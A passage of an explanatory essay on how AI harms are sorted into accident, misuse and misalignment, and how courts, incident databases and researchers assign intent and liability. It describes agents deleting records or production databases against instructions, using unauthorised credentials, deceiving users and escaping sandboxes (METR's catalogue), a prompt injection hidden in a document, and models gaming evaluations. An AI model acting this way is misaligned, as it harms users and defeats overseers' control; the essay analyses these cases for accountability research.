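# AI harms with and without adversarial intent: how they are evaluated, attributed and remedied

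## What counts as adversarial intent, and why the law asks about it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm through ordinary error, through deliberate misuse by people, and through actions the system takes that nobody asked for. Engineers who test these systems, investigators who trace a harm to its source, and courts that award damages all have to decide how much these differences matter. The answer depends largely on adversarial intent, which means aiming to cause harm or to do something one knows is forbidden or harmful to others. Criminal courts have weighed people's intentions for centuries, but whether the idea applies to a computer program, even by analogy, is a newer and less settled question.

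Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to move its patient records to a new database overnight. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. By morning, the agent has erased the records and the backups. Staff postpone operations, and a nurse who can no longer see a patient's allergy warning gives the patient penicillin. The patient spends two weeks in intensive care but survives.

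In one version of the story, a hospital technician writes a short program to delete temporary files but mistypes a folder name. The agent runs the program, as its instructions require, and the live records are deleted. In another version, a hacker hides an order in a document that the agent will read while moving the records to the new database. The agent cannot tell his order from the hospital's own and carries it out. In the last version, the new database keeps rejecting entries that do not match the old ones, and the deadline is near. With no faulty script or hacker involved, the agent deletes the old records against its instructions so that the mismatches disappear and the task counts as complete.

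The patient's injury is the same in each case, but little else is. The police will look for the hacker but not the technician. A trial run on a copy of the database would probably have exposed the mistyped folder and might have exposed the agent's shortcut, but it could not have exposed the hacker's document, which had not yet been written. A hacker abroad with no assets is hardly worth suing, so the patient sues the hospital or the company behind the agent instead, and must then show what that defendant did wrong.

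Hospitals already face the conditions for all of this. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials, in which 28% of health organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. Some 72% of the officials said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from the IT department. The survey comes from Imprivata, which sells digital security and so has an interest in raising alarm. But the dangers the article lists closely match the three versions: agents with broad access that remove information or modify doctors' orders, outsiders who take control of a physician's agent by feeding it prompts, and agents that do things their operators never requested.

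### Whose intent

Disputes over AI harm often involve three parties. The developer is the company that trains a model, the deployer is the business that puts it to work (here the hospital), and the user is the person who gives it instructions. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) treats every firm further up the supply chain as part of "the developer". This simplifies the analysis, but the firm that trains a model and the firm that builds an agent on top of it are often different, and each can blame the other.

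An accident is harm that nobody wanted and that the system was not steering towards, as in the case of the mistyped folder. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately brings about with an AI system, as the hacker does. Misalignment is a system's pursuit of ends or means that its developer and user did not want, as when the agent deletes records to finish sooner. Adversarial intent can therefore lie with a person or with the system. The hacker has it in the full human sense, while the agent that takes the shortcut has it, if at all, by analogy, in that it selects a forbidden act because the act serves its goal. An agent that follows the hacker's order has no such aim of its own and is only following the wrong instructions.

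*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses much the same division and bases it on which actor, if any, has bad intent. The user is the adversary in misuse, the AI system is the adversary in misalignment, and there is no adversary in what the paper calls mistakes. The paper adds structural risks, which are harms that arise from incentives and the interaction of many actors, where changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have helped. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) instead divides risks mainly by whether a person meant harm. It separates malicious use from malfunctions, which include both everyday unreliability and scenarios in which people lose control of a system.

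The DeepMind definition of misalignment depends on the system "knowing" that it acts against its developer's intent. Shah and colleagues use "knowing" to mean that the harm has an intrinsic reason, a factor in the system or its training that the system could in principle predict. The model need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in the system's surroundings. Their example is a system that jokes about death to a user who, unknown to it, is at a funeral, which they classify as a mistake.

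In the hospital case, the test would look for a reason inside the agent, such as a learned habit of taking shortcuts whenever a check stands between it and completion. If the agent deleted the records only because somebody had labelled them "temporary", the reason was extrinsic. This is a far wider notion of knowledge than any criminal court uses. Shah and colleagues count both a learned bias against minority loan applicants and a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user as misalignment. Saying that a system "knew" in this sense describes what its internals contain and does not imply guilt.

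A real case shows how hard it can be to distinguish harm with adversarial intent from harm without it. On April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent, made by Cursor and running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, did this in nine seconds with a single call to the cloud provider Railway. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records for customers who had come to collect a car.

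According to a post by the founder, Jer Crane, summarised in The Indian Express's *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, the agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task, found an access token stored elsewhere in the system, and used it to delete the data "entirely on its own initiative". It did not have to confirm the deletion. When asked to explain, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and admitted that it had "guessed instead of verifying". *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports a 30-hour outage and treats the deletion as a mistake after the agent misread its task.

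This would be an accident if the agent guessed wrong about what the token could reach, but going around a credential barrier to finish the task looks more like misalignment. The agent's confession does not settle the question, because a model can write a plausible account of its conduct whether or not that account describes what caused it. How to classify such cases is disputed, but the rental firms lost their reservations under either classification.

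### The scale of fault

Lawyers rank a person's state of mind on a scale from wanting a harm to having no fault in it. The higher levels of fault matter mainly in criminal law, where the state of mind a crime requires is called mens rea, but also in civil suits over deliberate wrongs. Most claims for compensation rely on the lower levels.

| Step | Example at the hospital | What the accuser must prove |
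|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A dismissed employee orders the agent to wipe the records because she wants the hospital to suffer. | The act, and that the harm was her aim. |
| Knowledge | A thief has the agent copy billing files and then overwrite the server to hide the theft. He has nothing against the patients but is aware that their records are on it. | The act, and awareness of the facts that make it wrongful. |
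| Recklessness | The IT manager reads that the agent deleted live files in two trials, and gives it deletion rights anyway. | Awareness of a serious and unjustified risk, and a decision to go ahead. |
| Negligence | The manager never checks whether the agent can reach the backups. A careful manager would have. | A duty of care, a breach of it, harm, and a causal link. What the manager was thinking is beside the point. |
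| Strict liability | The developer tested with care but sold an agent with a defect that makes it delete live records. | The defect, and that it caused the harm. Carelessness need not come into it. |

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers in the United States, explains what a defendant must have known to be guilty of a crime. Most ordinary criminal statutes require that the defendant acted knowingly, which means they were aware of the facts, even if they didn't know the act was unlawful. Some regulatory offences also require that the defendant knew the act was unlawful. A person who deliberately avoids learning the facts can count as knowing them.

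Prosecutors face an even higher bar when someone helps with another person's crime, because they must show that the helper acted with the purpose of making the crime succeed. This requirement protects most developers when a user commits a crime with a general-purpose model. Just Security contrasts two American prosecutions. Staff at the website Backpage edited prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on how to get past moderation, and prosecutors won convictions against its officers. FedEx carried parcels for illegal online pharmacies on the same terms as for everyone else, despite what the indictment described as repeated warnings, and the government dropped the case four days into the trial. A developer that sells the same agent to hospitals and thieves looks more like FedEx, while one that tunes its agent to help thieves avoid detection is closer to Backpage.

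Whether a defendant was reckless depends on the warnings they had. In the 1970s Ford sold the Pinto, a car with a vulnerable fuel tank. After a fire killed three people, Indiana prosecutors charged the company with reckless homicide, arguing that executives knew of the flaw and accepted it to save money. The jury acquitted Ford. The outcome was worse for Marjorie Knoller in California, who had ignored advice to muzzle her two dogs. They had lunged at or threatened people and other animals about thirty times before they killed a neighbour. The state's supreme court held that awareness of endangering another's life was enough for the malice that murder requires. When a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the distracted backup driver. If an AI developer had logged thirty incidents of an agent deleting files,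 those records would weaken its defence in roughly the way the earlier incidents weakened Knoller's, because they would be evidence that it had been warned.

Strict liability also presents obstacles for the patient. Under the American rules, as Herbosch describes them, the patient must show that the agent is a product, that the developer sold it, and that a defect in its unaltered state caused the damage. Courts have sometimes treated software that supplies information as a service rather than a product. Only some parts of product liability apply without proof of carelessness. Product liability also does not cover purely economic loss, which negligence law sometimes restricts too. This exclusion does not affect the patient, whose penicillin reaction is a bodily injury, but it may bar a claim by a car rental firm that lost a weekend's bookings.

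### Duty, causation and foreseeability

When no one acted with adversarial intent, most claimants end up relying on negligence. One element of negligence is duty, which means that the defendant owed care to the claimant. A hospital clearly owes this duty to its patients. According to Herbosch, developers have two main duties: to build reliable software and to give deployers adequate instructions. For an agent, those instructions include a clear warning that its output can be wrong.

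Breach means falling short of the care that a reasonable person would have taken. American courts sometimes express this through the Hand formula, from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A precaution is due when its burden *B* is smaller than the probability *P* of the harm multiplied by the size *L* of the loss:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose that a backup beyond the agent's reach costs the hospital $40,000 a year, that the yearly chance of a wipe, *P*, is 1 in 100, and that a wipe would cost $10 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, which is more than the backup costs, so a hospital that skips the backup is negligent. *P* is easy to estimate for a wipe caused by a mistyped folder, because typing errors occur at a fairly steady rate. But a hacker looks for a hospital without such a backup, so *P* rises where the precaution is missing.

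To prove causation, the claimant must first show that the harm would not have happened but for the breach. This may be simple when a database has been deleted but harder when an agent has given a doctor poor advice. Herbosch points out that courts have long dealt with the same problem in medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure how a patient would have fared under better treatment. The claimant must also show proximate cause, meaning that the harm was a foreseeable result of the conduct.

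Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, considers whether each kind of AI failure is foreseeable. She sees little difficulty with misuse, which falls under deliberate wrongs or negligence, or with malfunctions, which usually cause the kind of damage one would expect. Misalignment is harder because developers know that some agent will sooner or later pursue a goal by means nobody wanted, but they can seldom say which agent or what means. The answer then depends on how generally the court frames the question. It is foreseeable that an agent may take harmful shortcuts, but not that a particular agent will delete allergy records to clear a mismatch. Lior favors the general framing because, she argues, companies know of the problem and sell the systems anyway, and would otherwise escape liability altogether.

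Almost any harm is foreseeable if it is described generally enough, which is a problem for her argument. She herself cites the thought experiment of an AI that mines the whole earth to make paperclips as evidence that catastrophe is foreseeable. At that level of generality, the test excludes almost nothing. A court would need some middle level, perhaps the kinds of shortcut that the developer had already found in its own trials.

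### Why courts ask about intent at all

Courts consider motive partly because they assign blame. If their only aim were compensation, they could look at the injury alone. Criminal punishment can take away a person's liberty, and Just Security describes it as something society mostly reserves for people who did wrong deliberately. Few people would want to jail the technician for a typing error, even one that put a patient in intensive care.

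Deterrence is another reason the law asks about intent. Shah and colleagues observe that institutions limit deliberate harm partly by making it impossible and partly by making it unattractive through the threat of prison. That threat works on someone who is weighing whether to act. It does much less to prevent accidents, where it is more useful to put pressure on whoever could have paid for a safeguard. Herbosch builds the case for strict liability on this point. A patient harmed by a medical AI agent did not choose it and may not have known it existed, so leaving the loss with the patient does not improve anyone's behaviour, whereas putting it on the developer and deployer gives them a reason to improve the system. Herbosch would hold the developer strictly liable and judge the deployer by how much it knew of the agent's limits. But society also gains from better medical tools, and if developers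 bear every loss while others enjoy many of the benefits, they may build too few of them. Herbosch suggests insurance schemes or subsidies to cover part of the difference.

Intent can also make a case easier or harder to prove. A hacker who targeted the records can hardly argue that their loss was unforeseeable. But lawyers have to infer intent from conduct, as the Backpage prosecutors did from edited advertisements. In a criminal trial they must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claimant normally needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Ordinary damages repay the loss, but worse states of mind can bring fines, prison, or punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish and deter.

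None of these reasons applies neatly to a system that has no liberty or money to lose. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin warn that using AI could become a way to avoid liability that depends on intent. In United States libel law, for example, a public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or did not care. A public figure could not prove this about a language model that invented a crime, because the model has no malice. The rule exists to keep people from being intimidated into silence on public issues, which cannot happen to a program. Ayres and Balkin would therefore apply objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability, to the people and companies that design, deploy and use these systems. Under other theories, the law would attribute something like intent to the system itself.

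### Testing, attribution, remedy, and two starting positions

Every case of AI harm raises three practical questions: whether testing could have found the problem beforehand, how investigators established who or what was responsible, and what the injured party could obtain. For the hospital, testing might mean a rehearsal on copied data, red-teaming (in which people or programs act as attackers and search for inputs that make the system fail), or a propensity evaluation, which examines what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Investigators might attribute the harm using the technician's file history, traces of the intruder, or the agent's logs. The remedy depends on which of the parties responsible can still be made to pay.

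Some people would answer these questions the same way whatever the intent. The patient's two weeks in intensive care cost the same, and it seems unfair for compensation to depend on what happened inside a hacker's head or a neural network. There is some support for this view in engineering, since a backup that no agent has permission to delete would have saved the records from the script, the hacker and the shortcut alike. Similarly, Shah and colleagues argue that defences strong enough to withstand an adversary should also be sufficient against mistakes. They recommend restricting a possibly misaligned model's access and monitoring it constantly, as computer security experts do with an untrusted insider.

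The opposing school starts from the fact that adversaries, unlike errors, adapt to safeguards. If a hospital runs an agent through 3,000 realistic trials without an accidental deletion, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, assuming that real use resembles the trials. A hacker breaks that assumption by searching for the one document in a million that triggers a deletion. Shah and colleagues would therefore give their testers advantages over a real attacker, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. Misalignment can also break the assumption, because a misaligned system may behave differently under test. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

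The two schools disagree more about evidence than about barriers. Both accept a protected backup, but they disagree over whether a clean record in ordinary trials should count as evidence once an adversary is involved, and whether a developer that passed such trials has taken reasonable care. Shah and colleagues make the argument from adversary-proof defences about harm severe enough to damage humanity significantly, and one hospital's lost records are not that severe. The argument also holds only for defences that block the harmful act itself. A filter that screens for malicious requests would let the mistyped clean-up script through, because the request was innocent.

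## Sorting AI incidents into accident, misuse and misalignment

A clean test record proves different things depending on the kind of harm the test was designed to catch. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several ways to sort AI harms, and public databases now apply some of them to reported incidents. The schemes use different categories, and critics argue that some of these categories excuse people who should be held responsible.

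### From two categories to four

In early 2019 most analysts divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Accidents included any harm from a system that behaved in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain. They argued that policymakers then focus on that step, through ethics guidelines for engineers and punishment for culprits, and overlook earlier chances to intervene. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers how technology changes people's incentives and circumstances, and how those in turn shape the technology.

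Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the European railway system before the First World War. On one much-debated reading, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start and widen the war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. A harm has a structural cause if a more careful engineer or a better-deterred criminal would have made little difference. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such harms to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

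Zwetsloot and Dafoe also examine the self-driving car death in Tempe, for which prosecutors charged only the backup driver. They write that the car, whose vision system commentators first blamed, detected the pedestrian early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but Uber's engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe claim only that career and market pressure made such a decision more likely. The crash is not purely structural by their test, since one engineer who left the brake on might have saved the pedestrian.

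In 2025 Shah and colleagues kept structural risk but split the old accident category into misalignment and mistakes. The split matters because the remedies differ. They propose to counter misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from hostile users through security, access restrictions and monitoring. For misalignment, they would first try to train a better model, then monitor and restrict it in case the training failed. Their technical programme focuses on these two areas.

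The International AI Safety Report groups accidents and misalignment together as malfunctions. It also has a category of systemic risks, with chapters on the labour market and human autonomy. Despite the similar names, systemic risk describes where the harm falls, while structural risk describes how it came about. The Tempe crash, for example, had partly structural causes but only one victim.

Misuse and misalignment should be kept apart because reducing one can make the other worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that reliably does what its user wants will also do what a malicious user wants. They are writing about future systems with general intelligence, and they think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. The same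 tension can arise on a smaller scale. A hospital agent that has learned never to depart from its instructions won't delete records to clear a mismatch, but it may also follow a thief's instructions exactly.

### How databases record intent

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues at MIT, 2026) sorts 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications by cause, recording who acted (a human, an AI system, or other), whether the risk was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. A risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is unexpected. This definition of intent covers more than malice. A company that replaces its call centre with a chatbot expects the redundancies, so they count as intentional even though the company bears its staff no ill will.

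The three versions of the hospital story come out differently under the four schemes:

| What happened | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A technician mistypes a folder name | Accident | Mistake | Malfunction, if the AI failed at all | Human, unintentional |
| A hacker hides an order in a document | Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use | Human, intentional |
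| The agent deletes records to finish its task | Accident | Misalignment | Malfunction | AI, intentional or unintentional |

The last cell is undecided because the agent expected the deletion but not the patient's allergic reaction. The definition does not specify which of these outcomes the label describes, so a coder has to choose.

In the current edition, an AI system is the actor in 42% of the coded risks and a human in 38%. The remaining 21% arise from the interaction of the two or have no clear source. Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35%, and for the other 30% or so, the intent is unclear in the original document. About 62% of the risks arise after deployment, 13% before it, and 25% at both stages or at no stated time.

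*MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, breaks down the 2025 edition by combinations of these values. After deployment, intentional acts by humans account for 18% of all risks, unintentional acts by AI systems for 15%, and intentional acts by AI systems for 5%. These correspond roughly to misuse, accident and misalignment. Across all stages, intent is unclear for more than a quarter of the risks attributed to AI systems and about 15% of those attributed to humans. Writers on AI risk seem to find intent harder to identify in AI systems than in humans, or to be less inclined to try.

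These shares measure what researchers have written about. The repository can include the same risk twenty times if it appears in twenty frameworks. Slattery and colleagues also did not record how likely or severe each risk is.

The AI Incident Database is one source of reported harms, and it takes submissions from the public and from experts. Its *List of taxonomies* shows that entries carry several sets of labels. One set, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the harm, and another describes the system's goal and its technical failure. The MIT categories add the actor, intent and timing. A language model assigns these MIT labels, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that 1,600 incidents have been classified this way.

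In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, an older count, 51% of reported incidents were intentional. Malicious actors accounted for 35% of incidents overall and 57% of those from 2025, mostly through fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The initiative's *Incident timeline* shows that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share from incapable or unreliable systems fell.

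Incident reporting is voluntary, so the rise in reported misuse relative to accidents could reflect changes in what people notice as well as changes in what happens. About half of the reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images. A fake video of a politician is made to be seen, while a wrong entry in a hospital record may never reach a journalist.

The labels are also uncertain. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently coded ten incidents and then agreed on a final set of labels. The researchers compared eight language models' answers with those labels. The experts' own agreement on the severity of harm was only fair, at 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On causes, every model matched the final labels more closely than the experts had matched each other. This is limited evidence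 that the models label intent well, because the score for causes combines actor, intent and timing. Timing is easy to label correctly, since almost every incident in the database happened after deployment.

The other large collection is the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. According to Globaia, it has more than 14,000 entries, compared with more than 5,000 in the AI Incident Database. The second figure probably counts individual news reports. Several reports can concern one incident, which would explain why MIT's figure is 1,600. The OECD's monitor first separates incidents, where harm has occurred, from hazards, where it could have, and then labels the industry, the kind of harm and the people affected. It has no field for intent. When Claude models broke into three organisations' real systems during security tests in 2026, the OECD's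 AI-generated entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, attributed the events to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. That explains how the models could get in, but the entry doesn't say whether they had reason to think the systems were real.

### METR's catalogue of agents that overreach

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, includes only cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. It scores the agent's conduct in each case on two axes, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives examples such as breaking out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) or using resources the agent was not meant to have. Deception covers the steps the agent took to avoid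 detection or conceal what it had done, including lying to users, erasing evidence, and choosing a method because it is less likely to be caught.

Each axis has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Higher up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and at the top it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then ranks incidents within a tier. It scores overreach by how hard the same feat would have been for a human, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover.

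As of June 2026, the catalogue held 44 incidents, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. In five incidents, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. This is the catalogue's most useful finding for attributing harm, because the record of what the agent did survived.

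The 44 incidents are not a representative sample, so 25 out of 44 is not a rate of deception. METR took 18 from its own capability tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that cheated. Another 21 come from system cards, the reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. Three come from an OpenAI blog post, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. Anthropic may account for so many only because it publishes more, and METR cannot rule out that companies missed or withheld far worse incidents. METR excluded tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour, which makes the remaining cases harder to dismiss as staged.

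METR found that agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. On the lawyers' scale, which applies only by analogy, this behavior is closer to that of the thief who overwrites a server to hide his tracks than to that of the employee who wants the hospital to suffer. The PocketOS deletion would belong in the catalogue only if the agent had grounds to know that the access token lay outside its task, because an agent that simply guessed wrong did not overreach knowingly.

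### Objections to the categories

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger objects that the word "accident" absolves the people who research, develop or deploy a dangerous technology. He writes that they should have known better, and that some of them almost certainly did. He accepts neither good intentions nor a failure to predict the particular fault as an excuse. He is writing about existential risk, meaning disasters that could wipe out humanity, but his objection applies equally to the hospital's IT manager who reads about two trial deletions and carries on.

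Most of the replies dispute what the word "accident" implies. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people are blamed for accidents all the time. The presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant that partially melted down, assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind thought that calling a problem "structural" places less blame, because it suggests that nobody in particular did wrong. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX count as accidents, and people still hold Boeing responsible. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but he still worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think developers need only be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

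Seb Farquhar suggested that the two sides were compatible. Krueger had in mind harm that nobody intends but somebody allows through carelessness, which falls between a blameless accident and misuse. Lawyers call this negligence, and an incident database could record fault separately from intent. Krueger's objection is a good reason not to assume that "accident" means nobody was at fault, but it does not show that the category is useless.

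Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended the concepts of accident and misuse while granting that the terms might not be ideal. When an AI system does something terrible, he argued, its developers either intended that or did not. If a would-be dictator builds a system that he cannot control, Bensinger would call the result an accident, because what the dictator wanted had no bearing on what happened. He also opposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness", because engineers would examine their own thoughts, find nothing that felt reckless, and decide that the risk was low, when they should have been examining the AI. His own complaint about "accident" was that it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

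Krueger asked in return whether "intended" meant that developers had sought the outcome or only that they could predict it, and insisted that a known side effect is not an accident. The law also distinguishes purpose from knowledge. Bensinger's division works well enough for testing, since engineers look for the same defect whatever the developers intended. It is less suited to compensation and punishment, because it puts a developer who foresees the deletions and sells the agent anyway in the same category as one who had no warning.

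The researcher Katja Grace objects instead that the categories blur in concrete scenarios. In her example, Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. It will make his company thrive, but he suspects that systems of this kind will end up controlling everything in a few hundred years. He and many others buy it, and his suspicion proves right. The outcome serves the systems' strange goals, which suggests misalignment, but it happened only because people like Bob knowingly chose it, which suggests misuse. For the legislators who left the decision to Bob, it may have been an accident. Grace thinks such joint choices are a natural way for things to go wrong in an economy.

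Bensinger's rule for the dictator does not help here, because Bob gets what he wanted. One could instead stop requiring a single label and record Bob's choice, the system's goals and the missing regulation as separate causes. Courts do something similar when they divide responsibility among several defendants. The MIT repository only partly allows for combined causes, because its value for risks that arise from human-AI interaction also covers risks whose source is unclear.

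Großmann (2026) raises a third difficulty in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, arguing that nobody can infer misalignment from a bad outcome alone. An aligned system may cause harm by accident. It is also possible for a misaligned system to cause no harm. Intentions are not directly observable, so unless someone specifies them beforehand, almost any harm can later be described as unintended. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system would have been doing what its makers wanted by the standards of the time. If transformers later caused severe harm, judging it by its consequences would mean reclassifying it as misaligned.

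He compares this to negligence law, under which courts judge conduct by what a person could have known at the time. The hospital should therefore list beforehand which files the agent may delete and which credentials it may use. Investigators can then compare the agent's actions with that list, whether or not a patient was harmed. METR's catalogue already partly follows this approach by scoring what an agent did, not how much damage resulted. The scoring still depends on someone's interpretation of what the agent knew, which METR acknowledges is difficult when an incident is known only from a short public description.

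### Whom people hold responsible

Jurors will bring their own sense of who caused a harm, whatever the catalogues record. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) examined how people make such judgments in five online experiments with nearly 700 participants from the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants read a short story in which a user and an AI system each contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without that party's involvement.

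In the first experiment, 50 people read about a user who asks an AI system to make money. The system decides by itself to hack bank accounts. On average, participants rated the AI 80 and the user 42 for causing the loss.

The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. In the low-agency story, the user orders the hacking, so it is a case of misuse. The medium-agency story is the same as in the first experiment. In the high-agency story, the AI also sets its own goal. It wants influence, concludes that money would help, and hacks the banks. The medium- and high-agency stories are both cases of misalignment.

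| Who decided | Cause: user / AI | Blame: user / AI | Foresight: user / AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 82 / 62 | 87 / 47 | 81 / 52 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 51 / 80 | 50 / 74 | 42 / 69 |
| AI chose both | 48 / 78 | 49 / 73 | 41 / 69 |

All the differences between user and AI in the table are statistically significant. People's judgments depended on whether the AI had chosen the illegal means. Whether it had also chosen the goal made no significant difference to their judgments of cause, even though an AI that seeks power sounds far more alarming. People still gave the user who had asked only for money a blame score of about 50.

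Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. When the AI ordered the crime, participants still rated the human as the greater cause, giving the human about 83 and the AI about 57. When the AI asked only for money and the human chose to hack, the human scored above 90 and the AI below 30. People thus judged a human more harshly than an AI for the same act. The researchers suggest that this is because people see an AI as less free to refuse.

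The fourth experiment added the developer. In the misuse story, the developer's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants blamed the malicious user more than the developer, but thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm, and rated the two about equally as causes. In the misalignment story, the developer had skipped the tests, and participants rated it about as causal as the AI that did the hacking. Adding the developer lowered participants' ratings of the user and left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged.

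Ratings of how much the developer caused the harm and was to blame for it did not differ significantly between the two stories. Ignoring the test results would usually count in law as recklessness, and skipping the tests as negligence. A judge may need to explain that distinction carefully. The comparison is confounded, however, because the user was a criminal in one story and merely inattentive in the other.

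In the last experiment, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and an agentic tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the tool scored 78 for causing the loss and the language model 69. The user scored 25, half the score when the AI was described as a single system, even though the user's conduct was the same. If jurors react the same way, a deployer accused of careless supervision would benefit from having an engineer explain each component of the product to them.

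These results matter to lawyers because courts rely on common sense about causes. But a jury cannot order an AI system to pay, so in practice either a company pays for the harm people attribute to the AI or that harm goes uncompensated. The experiments don't show which people would choose, because participants rated everyone on separate scales and never had to divide a sum of money. Participants also worked alone, without a judge's instructions or opposing lawyers, and the story they read told them exactly who had done what, which is often the main thing in dispute in a real trial.

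The design also makes it hard to separate the effect of the AI's autonomy from that of the user's guilt. Between the low and medium stories, the AI gains the power to choose its means and the user is no longer a criminal, and either change could have shifted the blame. Carro and Lagnado's experiments cover misuse and misalignment, but none includes an accident in which the AI makes an honest error. They therefore do not show whether jurors would be more lenient towards the company behind the mistyped folder than towards the one behind the shortcut.

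## Biased hiring software and a false accusation: two lawsuits about unintended harm

American courts are hearing cases about AI harms that no person intended. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants claim that hiring software disadvantaged them because of their age, race, sex or disability. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely described him as an accused embezzler. Employment law allows some claims without proof that anyone meant to discriminate or was careless, while defamation law requires proof of fault. The applicants' case is still in court after almost four years, but Walters lost his before it reached a jury.

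### The applicants and the software

Derek Mobley, a Black finance graduate over forty, lost his IT job around 2017 and says he had anxiety and depression while looking for another. According to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, he sent more than 100 applications to companies that hire through Workday, a business software firm, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, and he concluded that no person had read his application. He sued Workday in February 2023.

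The case now concerns three features, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes from Workday's court filings. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch searches an employer's past applicants for people to suggest to recruiters. Workday maintains that its customers decide whether to turn these features on, how to configure them, and whom to hire.

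Hiring software can discriminate even if no one at the vendor or the employer intends it to. Anthony May, a Baltimore lawyer quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, gives the example of a firm whose executives all attended Ivy League colleges and played lacrosse. A program that learns from their records will look for more people like them. Shah and colleagues count such a learned bias as misalignment.

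Workday replies that its technology considers only job qualifications, not race, age or disability, and that it tests its products rigorously. The first point does not fully answer the complaint, because a program without an applicant's age may still have access to a graduation year, and the applicants allege that hiring tools can treat medical leave as a sign of illness.

### Treatment, impact and the vendor as agent

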